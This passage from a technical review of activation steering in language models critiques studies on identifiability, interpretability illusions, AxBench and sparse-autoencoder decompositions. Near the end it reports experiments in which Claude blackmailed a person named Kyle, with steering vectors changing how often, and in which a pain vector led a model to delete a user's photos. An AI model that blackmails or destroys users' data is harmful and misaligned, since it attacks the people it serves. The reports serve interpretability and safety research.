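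But the same multiple doesn't have the same relative strength in every model, because the raw vector was between 12% and 27% as long as a typical activation, with no consistent relation to model size. Wu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. They used some concepts to choose the layer and strength, and others to measure the effect. They also compared each concept with a rival. The Paris vector had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo vector had to do the opposite, and random vectors had to do neither.

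Between 71% and 100% of the 24 concepts passed in each of the five models, so steering can pass a test that compares a vector with its rival. This test is easier to pass than Xu and Sun's, though, because a vector that only made words like "Eiffel" more likely would pass. The effect was also weaker for abstract concepts such as freedom and justice than for objects, with averages of 7.5 and 20.4 in the 8B model.

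With these corrections, the effect of steering remained positive at every model size, but the upward trend was no longer significant. The estimated change was +0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. At the top of that interval, the effect would grow by about 3.3 between the smallest and largest of the five models, whose measured effects range from 6.9 to 17.2. Wu and colleagues therefore report "no detectable trend" and don't claim that size makes no difference. To claim that, they would have to decide how small a trend counts as negligible and test enough concepts or models to rule out a larger one.

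## Whether a steering effect identifies one representation

The Kantian and utilitarian vectors steered models in almost the same way, although Xu and Sun built them for rival theories. If different vectors can have the same effect, a successful steering experiment doesn't show which of them represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this problem is general. They argue that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data about a steered model's outputs can narrow the possibilities down to one vector.

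### Vectors that differ only where the output doesn't look

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the output depends only on the first. Adding (1, 0) raises the first number by 1. Adding (1, 5) does the same and also raises the second number, which doesn't affect the output. The two vectors are about 79° apart, yet they change the output in the same way on every prompt and at every strength.

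In a real model, a small push αv changes the output scores by approximately αJv. Here J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. If v₀ is a direction that the output ignores, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv

So v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v, which means infinitely many vectors have the same steering effect.

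Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the model's computation is smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts bring out different levels of the trait, and that the activation has some effect on the output. These assumptions don't guarantee that there is a direction with no effect on the output. A model has tens of thousands of output scores and only a few thousand numbers in an activation, so every direction could affect some score a little. The argument also needs the output to be insensitive to some directions, and to the same ones on every prompt, because J changes with the prompt. A model plausibly has many directions that barely affect its output. In that case the vectors would be nearly equivalent for small pushes, which is weaker than the exact result but still a problem for anyone trying to find a single correct fear vector.

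Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how much a model ignores is less convincing. They recorded activations on 200 prompts, counted the directions along which the activations varied noticeably, and treated the rest as ignored. They found about 60 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen 2.5 3B. But 200 activations can vary along at most 200 directions, so this method would label at least 95% of Llama's activation space as ignored regardless of how the model used it. A lack of variation also doesn't show that the output is insensitive to a direction. Activations hardly vary along a dormant direction in ordinary text, but pushing them along it affects later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified that the directions with little variation are the same as those the model ignores.

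### Five traits and a missing comparison

They tested the claim on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means vector at the middle layer from 50 pairs of prompts. They compared answers steered by this vector with answers steered by the same vector plus a random one at right angles to it. Separate classifiers scored how strongly each answer showed the trait.

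They also compared the difference-of-means vector with one from PCA, using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible.

| Trait | d after adding a random vector (Llama / Qwen) | Cosine between the two methods (Llama / Qwen) | Size of d between the two methods (Llama / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.06 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.14 |
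| Politeness | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.32 / 0.27 | 0.09 / 0.25 |
| Sentiment | 0.10 / 0.15 | −0.54 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.08 / −0.32 | 0.11 / 0.10 |
| Agreeableness | 0.19 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.02 |

Every value of d here compares one steered model with another. To interpret these values, we need to know how far the original vector moved the trait from its unsteered level. The paper plots the unsteered scores but gives no effect size for steering compared with no steering. If the agreeableness vector hardly makes answers more agreeable, a modified version won't either, and the two will look equivalent only because both have little effect.

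Sentiment in Llama is the most striking case, because the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions and d is only 0.19. The argument allows for this, since (1, 2) and (1, −2) in the two-number example have a cosine of −0.6 and steer identically. But the PCA vector points in the direction along which the activations vary most, which may have little to do with sentiment. Two vectors that both steer weakly would also give a small d.

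Steering may be weak when researchers use one fixed layer. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seem impossible to steer until researchers slightly change the tokens and layers they extract from.

One test did find a large difference between the original and modified vectors. On prompts like those used for extraction, Cohen's d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these traits. But Cohen's d divides the difference in means by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should normally make it smaller.

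The model's output scores also suggest that it doesn't ignore the added vectors. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to the steering vector moved them by another 40.9. Across the traits, the second shift was 85% to 105% as large as the first in Qwen and 54% to 84% as large in Llama. If the model ignored the added vectors, the second shift would be close to zero.

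Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the shift is smaller than the gap between steering with the original vector and steering with a random one, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. Geometry explains much of this. The modified vector differs from the original by one vector's length, while a random vector of equal length at right angles to the original differs from it by √2 times that length. A model equally sensitive to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios, 0.67 to 0.73, are close to this. Only Llama's, at 0.47 to 0.68, suggest that the model is less sensitive to the added vectors.

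They also suggest that the added vector changes many output scores without pushing consistently towards or away from the trait. This may well be right, but it would mean that the two vectors produce different outputs and the politeness classifier doesn't detect the difference. A broader set of measures might tell the vectors apart.

Other work gives better evidence that several vectors can have the same effect, because it reports that the vectors do steer the model. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors made from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average and none was clearly best, although they often had the opposite effect on individual examples. In 2024, jacob g w, a researcher posting on the forum LessWrong, described several steering vectors that produce very similar behaviour in one model.

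### What natural activations can rule out

Researchers can observe a model's activations as well as its outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath's setting allows this, but its formal definition counts two vectors as equivalent whenever they produce the same outputs. The model's ordinary activations might still provide evidence for one vector over the other.

A toy network from an older dispute shows how far this helps. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a network whose three hidden numbers are always (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The first number is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but dormant, since it is always 0.

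Suppose the input is 1, and we want the network to behave as if it were 5. We can take the part of the activation that lies along some direction and replace it with the corresponding part from a run with input 5. This is called subspace patching. Three directions all succeed:

| Direction | Activation after patching | Output | Can an input produce this activation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | No |
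| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | No |
| (1, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | Yes |

The first direction combines the disconnected number with the dormant one, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda call its effect an interpretability illusion. They consider the second direction correct because the third hidden number is the one that carries the input to the output.

Makelov and colleagues (2023) detect illusions by removing the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checking whether the patch still works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that the second direction also fails this test. After the removal, patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that such effects reflect how networks spread information over many numbers. There is no reason to expect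 natural variation to avoid directions that later layers ignore.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. In GPT-2, patching the MLP (the part of each layer that processes tokens separately) changed the model's answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original task right. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the patch shifted the model's preference between two names, which can change a lot without changing the answer.

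The reply shows that the test is faulty, but the concern behind the test remains, because the activation (3, 2, 1) never occurs in ordinary use. Natural activations rule out the first direction, but they also favour (1, 0, 1) over (0, 0, 1), even though the output depends on only half of (1, 0, 1). "The representation" could mean either the change in activations when the input changes or the part of that change that the network later uses. To identify the part it uses, researchers need to find the directions along which activations naturally vary and then test which part of that variation affects the output.

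Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions in the residual stream, where most of the emotion and personality vectors come from. They found a direction there that encodes which of two names came first and confirmed its role by tracing how other parts of the model use it. Nobody has a comparable account of the mechanism for pain or desperation, so a direction for either can't be checked in the same way.

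In language models, natural variation also depends on the texts, so it can include an irrelevant feature such as a night-time setting. Comparing several kinds of text helps with this problem. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared function vectors and concept vectors, which it built from different sets of attention components, and extracted each from English, French and multiple-choice prompts. The function vectors had larger steering effects, but the effects of the concept vectors were more stable across formats. Choosing a vector only by the size of its steering effect would therefore have favored the kind more closely tied to its prompt format.

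### One direction that steers for four tasks

Non-identifiability means that many directions can have the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) shows that a single direction can also have many effects. He tests whether a larger multiple of a direction means a stronger version of the same concept, and whether adding two directions combines their concepts. Both ideas often accompany the linear representation hypothesis.

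In the first experiment, he trained a single vector v and four strengths so that steering with v at each strength made the model perform a different task. One strength made it write with negative sentiment, and another made it perform an unrelated task. In the second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task, but their sum steered it toward a third task unrelated to either.

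Neither result could occur if the output changed in proportion to the push, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's approximation assumes. Doubling the strength would then double every change to the output scores, and adding two vectors would add their changes. Hewitt's vectors must therefore work outside the range where that approximation holds.

One objection is that Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with exactly these properties, and that averaging activations over stories about fear would not produce them. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too. He sees no reason to consider them or autoencoder features more natural than trained vectors, which he says steer better and degrade the text less. Anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples. He thinks such a definition may exist.

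The reply is right about where the burden of proof lies, but his experiments show only that a vector can be trained to encode unrelated tasks at different strengths, not that vectors typically do. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly. A difference-of-means vector for fear was not trained to change its meaning with strength, so it would be surprising if it encoded four unrelated tasks.

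One could call a steered activation natural if ordinary text could produce something close to it. Li and colleagues nearly met this standard in the maze by pushing the activation only as far as a real announcement does. Length is an easier criterion to apply but a crude one, because an activation can have a normal length and still point in a direction that no text would produce. The LessWrong post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* describes methods that rotate an activation towards a concept without changing its length, because adding a vector can push activations outside their usual range. These methods steer better on several benchmarks, but the post notes that earlier work had not properly tested whether keeping the length fixed is the reason.

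*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers another candidate. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. These vectors are natural in the sense that the model itself adds them. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, and found that these neurons' vectors steer about as well as trained methods. Checking whether such vectors keep the same meaning at different strengths would directly answer Hewitt's challenge.

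Until someone settles this, a steering result holds only for the strengths that researchers tested. In the experiments on Claude, for example, the anger vector first increased blackmail and then reduced it as the steering strength rose.

### Good detectors are often poor steering vectors

Whether trained vectors steer better, as Hewitt claims, depends on how researchers train them. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. For steering, a language model rated whether the steered model's answer included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score runs from 0 to 2, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes it zero.

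| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to make suitable answers likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
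| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Gradient descent produced both the best and the worst steering vectors in the table, so the training objective matters more than whether a vector was trained. Hewitt cites newer trained methods that do better, but his claim doesn't apply to every trained vector.

In AxBench, the linear probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does but steers less than half as well. If detection and steering both revealed the same representation, we would expect methods to rank more similarly on the two tasks. Word counts also detect the concepts, with an AUROC of 0.914. A language model generated AxBench's texts, and word counts exploit the regularities in such texts, so success at detection in this benchmark is weak evidence that a method finds abstract concepts.

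### Do steering vectors match autoencoder features?

If a steering vector represents a concept, it should be related to the SAE feature for the same concept. Shukla (*Behavior Is Not Representation*, ICML 2026) tested this on 950 concepts from AxBench and a collection of security concepts. Shukla broke down steering vectors from four methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B into SAE features and counted how often the matching feature was among the top 20.

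The best rate was 0.4%, or about four concepts in 950. The rate was not significantly above chance in any of the 20 combinations of method and layer. Vectors computed directly from activations lined up with some features, mainly those for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour most, but were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

Shukla interprets this as a disconnect between behaviour and representation. The result shows at least that two popular methods for finding a concept rarely find the same direction, but the mismatch could come from the steering vectors, the autoencoder or the labels on its features.

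Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give good reasons to suspect the autoencoder. They studied a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the same Gemma model. An SAE is designed to decompose whole activations, which are much larger in magnitude than steering vectors. The most active feature scored 95.04 when they passed the steering vector through the SAE, and still scored 89.06 when they passed in a vector of zeros. Four of the top five features were the same for both inputs. The decomposition therefore mostly reflected constants built into the SAE.

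Lengthening the vector doesn't solve this, because subtraction has removed components shared by all the ordinary activations the SAE was trained on. SAEs also can't give a feature a negative value. Of the features that were active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative examples, so a faithful description of the vector would need negative values for them. The SAE instead sets them to zero, and sometimes activates an unrelated feature that points in the opposite direction.

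A recovery test that passes steering vectors through the SAE in this way would probably fail even for vectors that do represent their concepts. This problem is less able to explain the right angles, since measuring the angle between a vector and a feature doesn't require the SAE to process the vector. Mayne and colleagues propose a fairer decomposition that passes the positive and negative examples through the SAE separately, then subtracts the results. Repeating Shukla's test with this decomposition would show how much of the failure comes from the method.

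AxBench also gives evidence against the automatic labels. Features chosen by these labels detect concepts with an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.917 for features chosen using labelled texts. For many concepts, the SAE therefore has a feature that detects the concept much better than the one whose label matches it. Wu, Arora and colleagues say that the labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. If a feature's label is wrong, a steering vector for the concept named in the label can't be expected to match that feature.

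Better labels wouldn't necessarily produce a match. The features chosen with labelled texts steered slightly worse than the original ones, at 0.157 against 0.165. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) argues that steering depends on which features are chosen. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) summarises its advice as preferring output-oriented features, which make the model write about a concept, to input-oriented features, which respond when the concept appears in the text. Labels based on the texts that activate a feature describe what it responds to. A vector trained to change what the model writes could therefore be at right angles to an input-oriented feature and still be close to an output-oriented feature for the same concept.

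The overall interpretability of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also only weakly predicts how well its features steer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how interpretable their features were with how well they steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

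Shukla's result is therefore better evidence that "the direction for a concept" is ambiguous than that steering vectors are unrelated to concepts. A model may detect a concept with one direction and express it with another. Both directions could then be useful, but neither would be the single representation of the concept.

### The concept or the likely answer?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether many of the directions said to represent a concept represent it at all. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, they study directions for correctness, social bias and safety in question answering, and propose that these directions mostly track how likely the model is to give each answer.

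An answer basin is the set of all responses that lead to the same answer, and its mass is the total probability of those responses. If a model answers "56" in 70% of its attempts at a sum, by whatever route, the basin for "56" has a mass of 0.7. Correct answers usually have more mass than wrong ones, so a direction for mass would look like a direction for correctness.

To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained correctness probes on two kinds of correctly labeled answer pair. The correct answer was much more likely than the wrong one in the first kind and much less likely in the second. On new questions, probes trained on the first kind chose the correct answer more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average probability per token. Probes trained on the second kind did worse than this baseline. This happened in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets.

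They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more likely answer in each pair as the positive example. On a set of science exam questions, these probes still chose the correct answer 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 65% for the baseline.

One steering experiment added a vector, computed from correct minus wrong answers, to Gemma 3 4B. The vector shifted the model towards whichever answer was already more likely, even when that answer was wrong, so it apparently strengthened the model's existing preference.

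These are good discriminant tests, and they count strongly against the claim that such a direction represents what is actually correct. They count less against the claim that it represents what the model believes is correct, because a model that believes a wrong answer will usually also give it a high probability. Distinguishing belief from answer probability would require cases where the two differ, such as when a model is instructed to lie. The steering result also comes from one small model and two datasets, and most of the experiments use a fixed list of answers.

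The hypothesis doesn't explain the most striking results on emotion and pain, and Yu and colleagues don't claim that it does. Without steering, Claude blackmailed Kyle in fewer than half of the runs, so a vector that only strengthened the likelier outcome would have reduced blackmail. The "desperate" vector increased it. The pain vector often made a model delete the user's photos, which it had never done without steering.

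The direction for giving in to a user is a more likely candidate. A model that is almost undecided between two answers should be easier to talk out of its first answer, so the direction might partly measure how probable that answer still is just before the model replies to the objection. Aamir and Bin Adil compared flips and holds on the same questions, which controls for a question's general difficulty but not for how each objection changes that probability. They could match flips and holds on that probability and extract the direction again. If the new direction no longer predicted flips, the original one would have been measuring indecision.
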